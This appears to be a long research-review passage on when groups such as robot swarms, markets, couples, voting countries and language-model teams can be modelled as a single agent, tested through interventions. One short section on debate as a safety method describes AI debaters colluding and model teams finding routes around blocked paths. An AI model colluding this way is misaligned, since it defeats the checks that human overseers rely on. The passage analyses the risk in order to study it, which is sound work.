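Engineers can build robot swarms that compensate for failed members. Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo (2009) explain in *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots* that a robot can repair a broken one or take over its task. In their method, according to Bjerknes and Winfield, the robots flash in time with each other like fireflies, which lets working robots detect failed ones and remove them. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes dealing with gradual faults before they hinder the swarm. In almost every test, this worked at least as well as reacting afterwards.

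A swarm like this would pass a test that removed one member, but its designers wrote the rule that makes it pass, so a model of the rules predicts the same success as a model of the goal. A better test would use a fault the designers had not planned for, such as a robot that keeps flashing on time but can't move. Under the rule, the other robots would not respond to this fault. An agent that wanted to reach the beacon, and could learn what was slowing it down, should eventually stop waiting for that robot.

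### Numbers that sort themselves

With real robots, an unnoticed feature of the hardware could always be responsible for a result. *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024) avoids this problem by studying a system made entirely of short, familiar programs. It uses the sorting of a row of numbers as a model of how an embryo's cells get into the right order. Normally, one program moves the numbers into order, but here each number is a "cell" that moves itself. Under the simplest of the paper's three rules, known as bubble sort, a cell compares itself with its neighbours and swaps places with one if the two are in the wrong order.

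The researchers then froze some of the cells. An immovable frozen cell can't move, and other cells can't move it. The researchers counted how many neighbouring pairs were still in the wrong order at the end. Under all three rules, the self-sorting rows had fewer of these errors than rows sorted by a central program. They describe this result as error tolerance, and the work as a whole as evidence of basic problem-solving abilities.

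For bubble sort, we can work out the expected number of errors from the rule. Cells swap only with their neighbours, so none can get past an immovable frozen cell, and the cells on each side of it are sorted separately. If there are m cells to the left of the frozen cell, the largest of them ends up beside it. That pair is in the right order only if the frozen cell is larger than all m, which has a probability of 1/(m + 1). Averaged over the frozen cell's 100 possible positions, this probability is about 0.052. The same is true on the right, so the expected number of errors is 2 × (1 − 0.052) ≈ 1.90. Zhang and colleagues found an average of 1.91.

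An agent-level model needs a goal, and the obvious choice comes from the researchers' own measure: as few neighbouring pairs in the wrong order as possible. Suppose the agent can make the same swaps as the cells, but is free to choose which ones. With one frozen cell, it can do no better than the cells do. With two, it often can. If 3 and 4 are frozen with 1, 2, 5 and 6 between them, the cells end up as 3 1 2 5 6 4, with two errors (3 before 1, and 6 before 4). The agent would choose 3 5 6 1 2 4, which has only one (6 before 1). Averaging over random rows of 100 cells gives different predictions for the two models:

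| Immovable cells | Expected errors from the cells' rule | Expected errors from the goal | Average over 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.91 |
| Two | 3.67 | 3.25 | 3.72 |
| Three | 5.35 | 4.55 | 5.37 |

The known code predicts the results almost exactly, but the goal predicts too few errors when more than one cell is frozen. A modeller could fix this by changing the goal to "as few pairs as possible in the wrong order anywhere in the row, neighbours or not". Sorting each part separately is the best way to achieve that, so the two models would then make the same predictions, and freezing more cells in this way could never distinguish them.

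The code predicts the results less well when frozen cells never start a move but let their neighbours move them. A pair that includes a working cell will end up in the right order, because the working cell will swap if it has to. Errors can remain only where two frozen cells are side by side. One frozen cell should therefore leave no errors, and the researchers found none. Three should leave at most two, but the researchers report an average of 2.64. Neither the code nor the goal explains the extra errors. Either some runs stopped before the cells had finished, or the program differed from the published description.

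Zhang and colleagues also looked for "delayed gratification", in which the row temporarily becomes less sorted and then gains more order than it lost. They measured the net gain as a fraction of the loss. With no frozen cells, this ratio was 0.24 for bubble sort and 1.10 for a second rule. With three frozen cells, it rose to 0.37 and 1.19 respectively. The third rule showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues interpret the increase as the row finding a way around its frozen cells.

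But a row can become less sorted without any obstacle or foresight. In the row 2 4 1 3, only one neighbouring pair is in the wrong order. Swapping the 4 and the 1 gives 2 1 4 3, where two pairs are wrong, and two more swaps sort the row. If we count every pair in the wrong order, neighbours or not, the total goes from three to two to one to zero. Each swap in bubble sort lowers this total by exactly one, with or without frozen cells, so by this measure the row never becomes less sorted.

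The working cells also don't compensate for the frozen ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that the cells have no instructions for dealing with a neighbour that can't move, and no way to check whether a move has helped. They accept that all the behaviour follows from the rules, but argue that predicting such behaviour in advance often needs other concepts. For bubble sort with immovable cells, however, simple arithmetic is enough to predict what happens.

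Other rows mixed cells that follow different rules, which is like replacing some members of a group with others who work differently. When all the cells sorted in the same direction, every mixture sorted the row completely. Rows that mixed bubble sort with the rule that needs the fewest swaps took about 1,741 swaps, compared with 2,449 for bubble sort alone and 1,096 for the other rule alone. When the two kinds of cell sorted in opposite directions, the rows settled with between 38% and 74% of cells in increasing order. The prediction that the row will end up sorted is therefore still good when the replacements use another method, but not when they sort in the opposite direction. We would expect both results from the cells' rules.

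### Markets with random traders

The economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced every member of a market at once. We can treat the market as one agent that aims to maximize the total gains from trade. The gain from a sale is the item's worth to the buyer minus its cost to the seller. A market's *efficiency* is the total gains its traders make divided by the largest total they could have made.

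Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives an example in which five buyers value a unit at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers each have a unit that costs them 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The best outcome pairs the three highest values with the three lowest costs, for a total gain of (10 + 8 + 6) − (5 + 3 + 1) = 15. If the buyer at 10 instead trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on, nobody makes a loss, but the total gain is only 5, an efficiency of 33%. Traders who only avoid losses can therefore miss much of the possible gain if they are poorly matched.

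*The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) describes a 1989 market in which twelve traders, mostly business students, bought and sold an unnamed item on a computer network. Each knew only their own costs or values. Economic theory predicted a price between $82 and $86, and prices soon settled in the low eighties. Gode and Sunder then ran the same market with twelve copies of a one-line program. Sellers asked for a random amount between their cost and $200, and buyers bid a random amount between zero and the item's value to them. The programs had no memory and did not try to maximize profit. Efficiency was still about 99%, virtually the same as with people. Gode and Sunder thought there must be a bug and spent months looking for it.

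This happens because of the rules of exchange. The market was a *double auction*, in which buyers can bid and sellers can ask at any time, and only the highest bid and the lowest ask count. In Tubaro's example, a buyer who values the item at 10 bids at random up to 10, so usually outbids one who values it at 2. The second buyer can trade only with the seller whose cost is 1, because every other seller asks more than 2. The auction therefore tends to match the buyers who value the item most with the sellers who can supply it most cheaply.

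The agent-level model correctly predicts this efficient outcome, but so does a component-level model in which no trader aims at efficiency or even at a large profit. The traders also don't compensate for one another, because each program bids at random however badly the others are doing. Random bidding doesn't guarantee efficiency, though. In Sunder's simplest mathematical version, the efficient outcome is for one particular buyer and seller to trade and for everyone else, however many there are, to stay out. Sometimes one of the others trades instead, and expected efficiency can fall to about 80%.

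Gode and Sunder credited the market's rules with most of the result. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that the random traders were not as mindless as they seemed. When Gode and Sunder let them bid above their values and ask below their costs, efficiency was much lower. Gode and Sunder called the ban on such offers a budget constraint that the market imposed. But a buyer with $100 can afford to bid $70 for something worth $60 to her, and the people running the market cannot know that the bid is too high, so only her own judgement stops her. Tubaro also concludes that the traders have more than zero intelligence, since they must be able to recognise a bad deal. This is a serious objection to Gode and Sunder's claim about rationality, but it does not help the agent-level model, because each trader still avoids losses alone.

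Gjerstad and Shachat also show that prices vary much more with random traders than with people. The standard deviation of prices within a trading period was typically 8.53 with random traders, 1.70 with people, and 1.74 in a model where traders learn from past offers which prices others will accept. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, add that random traders' average price can differ significantly from the theoretical price when supply and demand are not symmetrical. The way prices moved could therefore distinguish the random traders from the people, which efficiency alone could not do.

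A price ceiling set above the usual price does distinguish the agent-level model from the model of random traders. Suppose the government bans prices above $100 when the usual price is $84. The ceiling blocks none of the trades that an efficient market needs, so an agent aiming only at the largest gains would have no reason to respond, and standard equilibrium theory also predicts no effect. But random sellers would now pick amounts between their cost and $100 instead of $200, so their asks would fall. Gode and Sunder (2003) report in *Double Auction Dynamics* that such controls do affect laboratory markets, and that a model with random traders accounts for many but not all of the differences from standard theory.

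### Moving income from one spouse to the other

Members can also gain or lose influence while the membership stays the same, for example through a new voting rule in a committee or a change in who receives a family's income. If a couple is one agent with one budget, it should not matter which of them receives the money. As the economist Robert Pollak explains, this is the traditional "unitary" model of the family, in which a couple chooses its purchases x to

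maximise U(x), subject to total spending = y_w + y_h

where U is the couple's shared utility function and y_w and y_h are the wife's and husband's incomes. Only the sum of the incomes appears, so moving £20 from one to the other should change nothing. Economists call this *income pooling*. It is an unusually risky prediction for an agent-level model, because any reliable shift in spending counts against it.

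In the rival model, two people with different preferences bargain over what to buy. In a simple version, the couple chooses purchases to

maximise μ × U_w(x) + (1 − μ) × U_h(x), subject to the same budget

where U_w and U_h are the wife's and husband's own utility functions, and μ is the wife's influence, which grows with her share of the income. Say that she would spend 30% of any budget on the children and he would spend 10%. If she receives £100 of their £300 a week, and her influence gives her control of that share, they spend £50 on the children. If £20 of his income then goes to her instead, they spend £54. A defender of the unitary model could say that the couple is still one agent and its goal has changed with the payments, but that would be the bargaining model under another name.

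Unchanged spending would not prove that the couple is one agent. Suppose both spouses pay towards the children out of their own money. If £20 moved from the husband to the wife, he could put in £20 less and she could put in £20 more, leaving the family's spending the same.

Wages are a poor way to run this test because a wife who starts earning more may also have less time to cook, so the couple may buy more takeaway meals whether or not she has gained influence. Economists have therefore looked for changes in benefits that the couple did not choose. Between 1977 and 1979, Britain phased out a tax allowance for parents, which usually raised the father's take-home pay, and replaced it with child benefit, a cash payment to the mother. *British tax credit simplification, the intra-household distribution of income and family consumption* (Fisher, 2015) reports that the amount moved was about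 6% of an average household's spending.

In 1997, Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales published a study of the change, using a national survey of family spending. They looked at clothes because it is usually clear whether a man, a woman or a child will wear them. Spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to men's, as the bargaining model predicts if mothers care more than fathers about both.

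This evidence is weak because something else might have changed at the same time, such as fashions or the number of women with jobs. Hotchkiss (2005), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, repeated the comparison for couples without children, who received no child benefit. Their spending on women's clothing also rose relative to men's. She considered other explanations for the pattern and found that none could rule out either bargaining or pooling.

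Another economist, Jennifer Ward-Batts, reported in 2008 that childless couples showed no similar shift, and concluded that the families had not pooled their income. Fisher gives her estimates for families with children as a rise of about 22% in women's clothing and a fall of 43% in men's. Ward-Batts also found that families spent a larger share of their income on toys and pocket money, and less on cigars, pipe tobacco and snuff. These changes make fashion a less likely explanation. But her disagreement with Hotchkiss about childless couples matters, because those couples are the best available guide to what families would have bought without the reform.

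Fisher tested the prediction again with a reform in 2003. Britain had been paying a tax credit to low-income working families, usually through the father's wages. It then moved much of this money into a new Child Tax Credit for whichever parent was the children's main carer, which was the mother in 87% of couples. For a family with two children, the payment was about 8% of weekly spending. Fisher used surveys of 3,757 couples with children from 2001 to 2005, and compared those where the man's pay was in the bottom quarter with those where it was in the middle half, who were less affected. The effect of the reform on each kind of spending is

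(low-income spending after ÷ before) ÷ (middle-income spending after ÷ before) − 1

with adjustments for income, family size and other differences.

| Spending on | Estimated effect | Clear of zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Women's clothing | +14.5% | No |
| Men's clothing | +4.7% | No |
| Gambling | −34.2% | Yes, but not as a share of total spending |
| Maintenance for a former partner or children | −40.6% | Only without the best-paid fifth of the low-income group |
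| Holidays | −27.2% | Only without the best-paid fifth of the low-income group |
| Home improvements | Very large rise | Yes |

Spending on toys, games and musical instruments also rose. Fisher concludes that it mattered who received the money. He suggests that a man who thinks the relationship might end will prefer a holiday now to home improvements he may not be there to enjoy.

The clothing results do not replicate those from the 1970s, but they only partly contradict them. Fisher's margins of error for women's clothing range from a fall of about 11% to a rise of about 47%, which includes Ward-Batts's 22%. For men's clothing, they rule out a fall as large as 43%. Fisher points out that clothes had become much cheaper, falling from about 12% of household spending in the 1997 study to 5% in his, so couples may have had less reason to argue about them.

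The rise in spending on home improvements is fragile evidence against pooling, although it looks like the strongest. Fisher reports a rise of 108.6%, but applying the formula he uses for the other items to his coefficient of 2.473 gives about 1,086%. Low-income couples had been spending £1.31 a week on their homes. The middle-income average was £7.89, with a standard deviation of £96.79, so it probably reflected a few very large bills. If fewer such bills fell by chance in the later years, the low-income group would seem to have increased its spending by far more than it did. Fisher also tested 14 kinds of spending, and his correction for this allows about a fifth of the apparent effects to be false.

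The 2003 reform changed both the payment's name and its recipient. A couple acting as one agent might spend more on toys because the payment was now called a *child* tax credit. That would contradict the strict unitary model, in which only the couple's total income matters, but it would not be evidence of bargaining. The new name also would not explain why the couple gambled less.

More recently, researchers have mostly stopped asking whether couples pool their income. *Gender inequality in expenditure Great Britain 1978 to 2019* (2025) uses spending on men's and women's clothes to estimate women's share of the adults' consumption. The method assumes that each adult has a share, so it measures inequality within couples and does not test whether a couple acts as one agent.

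Evidence from poorer countries is mixed. Fisher cites a study that found pooling in Brazil, and others from South Africa, Ivory Coast and Mexico in which children benefited when women's bargaining position improved. He notes that rich countries have had no recent randomised trials. In such a trial, a government could choose at random whether to pay the same benefit, under the same name, to the wife or the husband in each couple. The unitary model predicts that the two sets of couples will buy the same things.

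## When does a one-agent model correctly predict the effects of interventions?

A model of a group can correctly predict the effects of one change but not those of a similar one. Counting healthy robots correctly predicted how Bjerknes and Winfield's swarm would cope with dead robots, but not with robots whose motors had failed while their lights still worked. Jørgensen and colleagues use tools from causal modelling to state exactly which changes a one-agent model correctly predicts the effects of.

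### Simplifying a causal model

A *causal model* lists variables and gives a rule for calculating each one from the others. An *intervention* replaces one of these rules with a value the experimenter chooses. For example, if rain makes a road wet, hosing the road sets it to "wet" whatever the weather, but does not make rain more likely.

A simplified model can fit ordinary observations and still wrongly predict the effects of interventions. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of total cholesterol, which researchers once thought was important for the risk of heart disease. Trials that changed people's diets gave conflicting results about whether raising it did harm. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is bad for the heart, and HDL, which is good for it. Adding 20 units of LDL raises the total by as much as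 adding 20 units of HDL, but the effects on the heart are opposite, so a model that contains only the total cannot predict both effects correctly.

A *causal abstraction* is a simpler causal model that makes the same predictions as a detailed one for a stated set of interventions. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) explains this requirement by comparing two procedures. An experimenter can intervene in the detailed model, work out what happens, and then simplify the result, or she can translate the intervention into the simple model and work out what happens there. If the simple model is an abstraction, both procedures give the same result for every intervention in the set.

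The choice of interventions matters as much as the choice of variables. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, 99 voters fall into three groups of 33, and voters in the same group respond in the same way to two campaign advertisements. A simple model keeps the advertisements but replaces the individual votes with a total for each group, and the overall count with the winner. This model is an abstraction of the detailed one if the only interventions are running or withholding the advertisements. Beckers and Halpern leave out interventions such as forcing voter 3 to vote yes, which have no obvious counterpart in the simple model because it doesn't represent individual voters. Removing one ant from a team raises the same difficulty for a model that treats the team as a single agent.

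### From members to one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to groups whose members make choices. Like Kenton and colleagues, they distinguish ordinary variables, such as the street a courier takes today, from mechanisms, such as her policy for choosing streets or the pattern of road closures.

To compare a group with a single agent, the modeller first decides which parts of the detailed model each part of the simple one stands for. A function τ then turns detailed outcomes into simple ones, for example by turning the movements of four riders into "the box arrived". Another function, ω, turns interventions on the detailed model's mechanisms into interventions on the simple model's. The simple model is an abstraction if

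P(τ(V) | M, y) = P(V* | M*, ω(y))

for every intervention y that ω translates. M is the detailed model and V its ordinary variables, while M* and V* belong to the simple model. On the left, the experimenter intervenes on the group and then simplifies the outcome. On the right, she simplifies the intervention and applies it to the one-agent model.

One of the interventions is to do nothing, so the models' predictions must also match for undisturbed behaviour. The equation compares probabilities, so matching only on the most likely outcome is not enough. Jørgensen and colleagues call the abstraction *strong* if every intervention on the simple model also corresponds to at least one intervention on the detailed one.

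An abstraction need not contain an agent. For example, temperature and pressure summarise the movements of gas molecules, but a gas has no goals. Part of the simple model is an agent only if its policy is a rational response, given some utility function, to every possible setting of the other mechanisms. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use *best response* rationality, under which a policy is rational if no other policy would have a higher expected utility with everything else held fixed.

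In symbols, their condition for a *non-trivial* agent is that, for at least two of these settings, c and c′,

P(choice | observations, c) ≠ P(choice | observations, c′)

With the same observations in front of it, a non-trivial agent will sometimes choose differently because the world works differently.

### An actor and a critic

Their main example is a common design for programs that learn from rewards, in which a *critic* estimates how much reward each action will bring and an *actor* takes the action with the highest estimate. The program as a whole seems to pursue reward, although neither part has reward as its own goal. The critic's utility depends on how accurate its estimates are, and the actor's utility depends on what the critic estimates.

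In the simplest version, the actor chooses once between action 0 and action 1, and the action leads to one of two states. If action a leads to state 1 with probability s(a), and states 0 and 1 bring a reward with probabilities r₀ and r₁, the critic's most accurate estimate for the action is

Q(a) = s(a) × r₁ + (1 − s(a)) × r₀

Q(a) is the probability of a reward after action a, so a single agent that wanted the reward would also calculate it and choose the same action as the actor. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the one-agent model is a strong abstraction of the actor and critic, whatever the probabilities are.

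Suppose only state 1 brings a reward, and actions 0 and 1 lead to it with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. The critic estimates these probabilities correctly, and the actor takes action 1. If an experimenter changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the critic's best estimates change to match, and the actor switches to action 0. The one-agent model predicts both choices, and its agent is non-trivial because its choice changes with the probabilities.

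The proof solves a puzzle that Kenton and colleagues had raised. The system steers towards the rewarded state, yet a standard method for reading an agent's incentives off a causal diagram suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has any incentive to influence the state. Kenton and colleagues had proposed the one-agent diagram as an accurate, less detailed description, and the proof gives a reason to accept it. A developer who checked the incentives of each part separately could miss the whole system's incentive to influence the state.

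A further case, which is not in Jørgensen and colleagues' paper, shows where the one-agent model stops working. Suppose that somebody freezes the critic at its old estimates before the probabilities change:

| Situation | Critic's estimates for actions 0 and 1 | Actor's choice | One-agent model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities (0.2 and 0.8) | 0.2 and 0.8 | Action 1 | Action 1 |
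| New probabilities (0.9 and 0.1), working critic | 0.9 and 0.1 | Action 0 | Action 0 |
| New probabilities (0.9 and 0.1), frozen critic | 0.2 and 0.8 | Action 1 | Action 0 |

With the critic frozen, the actor keeps choosing action 1 and gets a reward one time in ten. The one-agent model predicts action 0 and a reward nine times in ten.

The proof is still correct, because its ω translates interventions on the action, the state and the reward, but not on the critic. The one-agent model has no critic, so freezing the critic has no counterpart in it. The proof therefore guarantees the model's predictions when the environment changes, but not when the critic fails. Kenton and colleagues had already noted that changing where the actions lead does not alter the actor's best policy if the critic's rule stays fixed.

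A modeller could make the one-agent model agree with the detailed model by translating "the critic is frozen" into "the agent's action is fixed at 1", but only after using the detailed model to find out what the actor would do. Beckers and Halpern warn that choosing the map between interventions separately from the map between states can hide important differences between two models. In their stricter definition, the map between states determines the map between interventions.

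After any change, a real critic also behaves like a frozen one until it has enough experience to correct its estimates. Jørgensen and colleagues model the state in which every member has finished adjusting to the others, and they acknowledge that such models are not well suited to analysing the learning itself. A one-agent model may therefore correctly predict where a system will settle but be wrong about what it does before then.

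### When no member changes its policy

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove (Proposition 16) that a collective agent cannot be non-trivial if three conditions hold. The conditions are that the one-agent model is a strong abstraction of the group, that it preserves every difference in what the members behind the agent can observe, and that none of those members ever changes its policy, however the other mechanisms change. The agent's policy could then change only if some member's policy changed, which the third condition rules out.

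The condition about observations is necessary because leaving out something the agent observes can make a fixed policy seem to change. Suppose a rider always takes the bridge in dry weather and the tunnel in rain. She will take the bridge 90% of the time when it rains on one day in ten, and 40% of the time when it rains on six days in ten. A modeller who could not see the rain would think her policy had changed, even though she was following the same rule.

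The paper suggests that results like this could provide some assurance about *debate*, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other to help people find the truth. Debate relies on the systems being opponents. If they colluded, they would in effect be a single agent with some other aim.

Once a language model's training has finished, it has a fixed policy for turning text into actions. A message saying that the laboratory has moved is a new observation, so the model's behaviour may change completely while its policy stays the same. A team of such models could therefore meet every condition of the proposition and still find another route when somebody blocked the usual one. The team would lack non-trivial agency in the formal sense but could still behave in the way that worries developers.

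### Two agents with the same goal

Members who want the same thing may still fail to act as one agent. In another of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Their shared utility is 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and 0 if they choose differently. A single agent controlling both choices would choose 1 for both. Two separate agents could also do this, but they could get stuck at 0, because if only one switched, the utility would fall from 1 to 0. The detailed model has two stable outcomes and the one-agent model has only one, so the consistency equation fails.

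Two couriers who usually meet at an old bridge to hand over the box could get stuck in this way. Suppose a new bridge opens that would make the delivery faster, but the couriers cannot contact each other and each expects the other at the old one. They keep going to the old bridge even though both would prefer the new one, whereas the one-agent model predicts an immediate switch. When there was only one bridge, their behaviour could not have distinguished them from a single agent.

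The result depends on how the agents reason about each other. Under what Jørgensen and colleagues call *first mover* rationality, each agent assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. Each expects choosing 1 to give a utility of 2, so both choose 1, and the one-agent model becomes a strong abstraction. Sharing a goal is therefore not enough to make a team one agent, a distinction that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm misses.

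### Five countries voting on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues also tried their approach on a larger group, in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

U = a × q − b × q² − d × Q²

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country, Q is the total for all five, and a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. An intervention lowers a for individual citizens by different amounts, as a tax or an advertising campaign might.

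The one-agent model treats each country as an agent with a utility function of the same form, using A, B and D in place of a, b and d. Given the world total, the best choice for a country is

q = A/(2B) − (D/B) × Q

so only the ratios A/B and D/B affect the result. Jørgensen and colleagues assumed that the interventions change A/B and leave D/B alone. For two of the three voting rules, they estimated D/B by intervening only on citizens of other countries and measuring how the country's own pollution responded to the world total. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to turn the changes to all 1,000 citizens into a value of A/B for each country, and tested it on 500 interventions that it had not seen.

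They ran this with three voting rules. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their utility functions, a system of payments makes honest reporting their best strategy, and the country chooses the pollution level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under the random dictator rule, a citizen picked at random decides for the whole country. The baseline always predicts the pollution level without any intervention, or the average level for the random dictator.

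| Voting rule | Average error of the baseline | Average error of the one-agent model | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | +9.3% |

The errors are totals for the five countries. The simulation gives only weak support for using the last column to rank the voting rules by how far each turns a country into one agent.

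The one-agent model was bound to work under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, because the country maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities, and a sum of functions of this form has the same form, with A, B and D as the totals of a, b and d. Jørgensen and colleagues note that the match is exact and use this case as a check. The remaining error of 0.062 therefore comes from estimating the model, not from the countries' behaviour. An exact match is not guaranteed under median voting, so the low error there is more informative.

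The baseline is easy to beat, however, because it predicts that campaigns against pollution will have no effect. Almost any model that predicted a fall of roughly the right size would do much better. A stronger baseline would be a neural network that predicted each country's pollution directly from the interventions on its citizens, without treating countries as agents.

The 500 test interventions came from the same distribution as the training ones, and no citizen's a ever fell by more than 0.1, so this was not a transfer test either. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators*, show how badly a simplified model can do on a new kind of intervention. They simulated an epidemic person by person, then trained simpler models to predict only how many people were susceptible, infected or recovered. On tests that included lockdowns,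 their most accurate kind of model had about 5.5 times as much error when trained without lockdowns as when trained with them. In one example, the version trained without lockdowns predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections. That version had about 30% less error than the other on tests without lockdowns, so testing only under familiar conditions would have favoured the wrong model.

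Dyer and colleagues also warn that a model with a low average error can still have a large error for one intervention. For example, a country could respond like a single agent to nearly every tax but not to the one the government is considering.

The most serious problem is the freedom of the mapping. Rearranging the formula for a country's best choice gives

A/B = 2 × (q + (D/B) × Q)

so there is a value of A/B that fits any level of pollution. If D/B is 0.4, a country that pollutes 1.5 units out of a world total of 8 is behaving rationally with A/B = 9.4. If it had polluted 3 units out of 9.5, it would have been rational with A/B = 13.6. The network supplies one number for each country, and there is one level of pollution per country to match. Treating the countries as agents therefore rules out no result at all in this test. The low errors show that the network learned how pollution depends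 on the interventions, which it might have done equally well without any utility functions.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result of this kind for neural networks. Under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm. They found perfect matches between an algorithm for a language task and language models with random weights, which could not do the task. They conclude that researchers can learn nothing about how a network works from causal abstraction unless they restrict the mapping. Jørgensen and colleagues let whoever applies their definition choose the restrictions, because they think the right ones depend on the context.

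One suitable restriction would let each country's A/B depend only on interventions on its own citizens. In the simulation, the network receives input from all 1,000 citizens, so a tax in one country can change another country's supposed goal. With the restriction, a country's response to its neighbours would have to come from its goal, and the prediction could be wrong.

A stricter version would give the model only the total size of the intervention in each country. Suppose a country has three citizens whose preferred levels of pollution are 2, 4 and 9, they differ only in a, and world pollution does no harm. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting then chooses the average, 5, and median voting chooses 4. A campaign now persuades one citizen to want 3 units less:

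| Who changes their mind | Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Median |
|---|---|---|
| The citizen who wanted 4 | Falls from 5 to 4 | Falls from 4 to 2 |
| The citizen who wanted 9 | Falls from 5 to 4 | Stays at 4 |

A one-agent model given only the size of the campaign could predict both results under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, but not under median voting. Like the test in which economists moved income from one spouse to the other, this test changes who is affected while keeping the total the same.

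The random dictator's result can also be interpreted differently. Once chance has picked the dictators, each country acts exactly like one agent, because its dictator's utility function has the form that the one-agent model requires. That utility function changes from one vote to the next with the dictator. The network was given what had happened to every citizen but not who would be dictator, so it could not have predicted individual results accurately. A one-agent model with a randomly chosen goal might still give the right probability for every level of pollution, as the consistency equation requires. The error in a single predicted level does not measure whether those probabilities are right. The rise of 9.3% therefore shows that the result of the draw was unpredictable, not that the countries failed to act as agents.

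### Fitting an agent to a group's choices

Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025), in *As One and Many*, also treat a voting group as one agent, but they fit the agent to the group's behaviour, as psychologists fit models to people. Their simulated members follow *active inference*, a theory in which an agent chooses actions it expects to produce the observations it prefers. The group repeatedly chooses one of three slot machines, which produce the outcome most members prefer with probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. One component passes each outcome to the members, who know these probabilities and vote for a machine. Another component chooses a machine for the group, with each machine's probability equal to its share of the votes.

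Waade and colleagues fitted a single active inference agent to the group's choices and estimated one number, α, which measures how reliably the agent picks the option it considers best. They first checked whether they could recover α from the behaviour of an agent whose α they knew. They could for values up to 1. Above that, the agent made the same choice nearly every time, so raising α further made no visible difference.

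They then ran four simulations with groups of 4, 8, 16 and 100 members:

| Members and voting | Estimated α for the group |
|---|---|
| Identical members, choice in proportion to votes | The same as each member's α |
| Members with different α, choice in proportion to votes | Rises with the members' average, but less than proportionally |
| Members with different α, most votes wins | Much higher, especially in large groups |
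| Members who prefer different outcomes, choice in proportion to votes | Much lower |

A group of identical members that chooses in proportion to votes behaves like any one of them, because this rule is the same as picking one member at random and following that member's vote. If the option with the most votes wins instead, individual mistakes tend to cancel out. For example, if each of 100 members has a 60% chance of voting for the best machine and a 20% chance of voting for each of the other two, the best machine will almost certainly win. So the voting rule affects how reliable the group seems as an agent, even when the members stay the same.

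Other researchers have derived a group's model from its members instead of fitting it. *Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (2022) describes specially designed agents whose joint behaviour is mathematically equivalent to a form of inference by the whole group. The equivalence is "very fragile" and breaks after simple changes to the members' models or interactions. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026) instead starts from the whole group, modelling what a school of fish would believe about how darkness varies nearby, and proposes that the fish carry out this inference through their collective movement.

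Fitting can be used on more kinds of group than these derivations can, but it produces a value of α whether or not the group resembles an agent. Waade and colleagues did not compare their one-agent model with any rival. In the simulation where members preferred different outcomes, the fitted agent has one preference and often fails to act on it, while the group's members reliably vote for different things. Removing everyone who preferred the less popular outcome would make the group's choices much more consistent, but this could not be predicted from the fitted agent.

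Nor did they use an agent fitted under one set of conditions to predict behaviour under another. For some mixed groups it would fail. Suppose that half the members of a group always vote for the best of three machines and the other half vote at random. If the group chooses in proportion to votes, it picks the best machine with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. A single agent of the kind Waade and colleagues fitted picks it with probability

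P = e^(αg) / (e^(αg) + 2)

where g measures how much better the best machine is than each of the other two. Setting e^(αg) to 4 gives exactly 2/3, so the agent fits the group perfectly. If an experimenter then doubles g and tells every member, e^(αg) becomes 16 and the one-agent model predicts that the group will pick the best machine 89% of the time. The group will still pick it 67% of the time, because half its members were already choosing correctly and the other half take no notice of g.

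## What do tests on teams of language models show so far?

Teams of language models should be easier to test than ant colonies or married couples, because an experimenter can copy a team exactly, run it hundreds of times, delete a member halfway through a task and read every message. Yet no published study appears to have fitted both an agent-level and a component-level model to the same team and compared their predictions under new conditions. Researchers have carried out only separate parts of such a test. Most measured how well teams perform, but Jørgensen and colleagues point out that how well a group solves problems is a separate question from whether it is one agent.

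*Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. The researchers fitted two models to the same simulated population. One predicts whether each agent will engage with an event or post, and the other uses only two parameters to model the population's overall level of engagement. The population model matched the overall curve better, partly because the researchers fitted it to that curve and fitted the other model to individual decisions. The population model contains no goal, so it does not treat the population as an agent.

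### Predicting a group from its members

Component-level models can do well when researchers can measure each member's rule directly. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated social networks of 1,000 agents, all running the same small language model. Each agent learns how many of the accounts it follows have shared a political post, and decides whether to share it too. Beforehand, Baumann and Starnini put the same question to a single agent 200 times for each combination of m sharers among k accounts. This gave them f(m, k), the probability of sharing at one exposure. An agent decides again whenever another of its contacts shares, so the probability that it has shared by the time m of them have is

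F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

This formula closely predicted how far posts spread through the full networks and how many initial sharers a post needed before it spread widely. These predictions are the component-level half of a transfer test.

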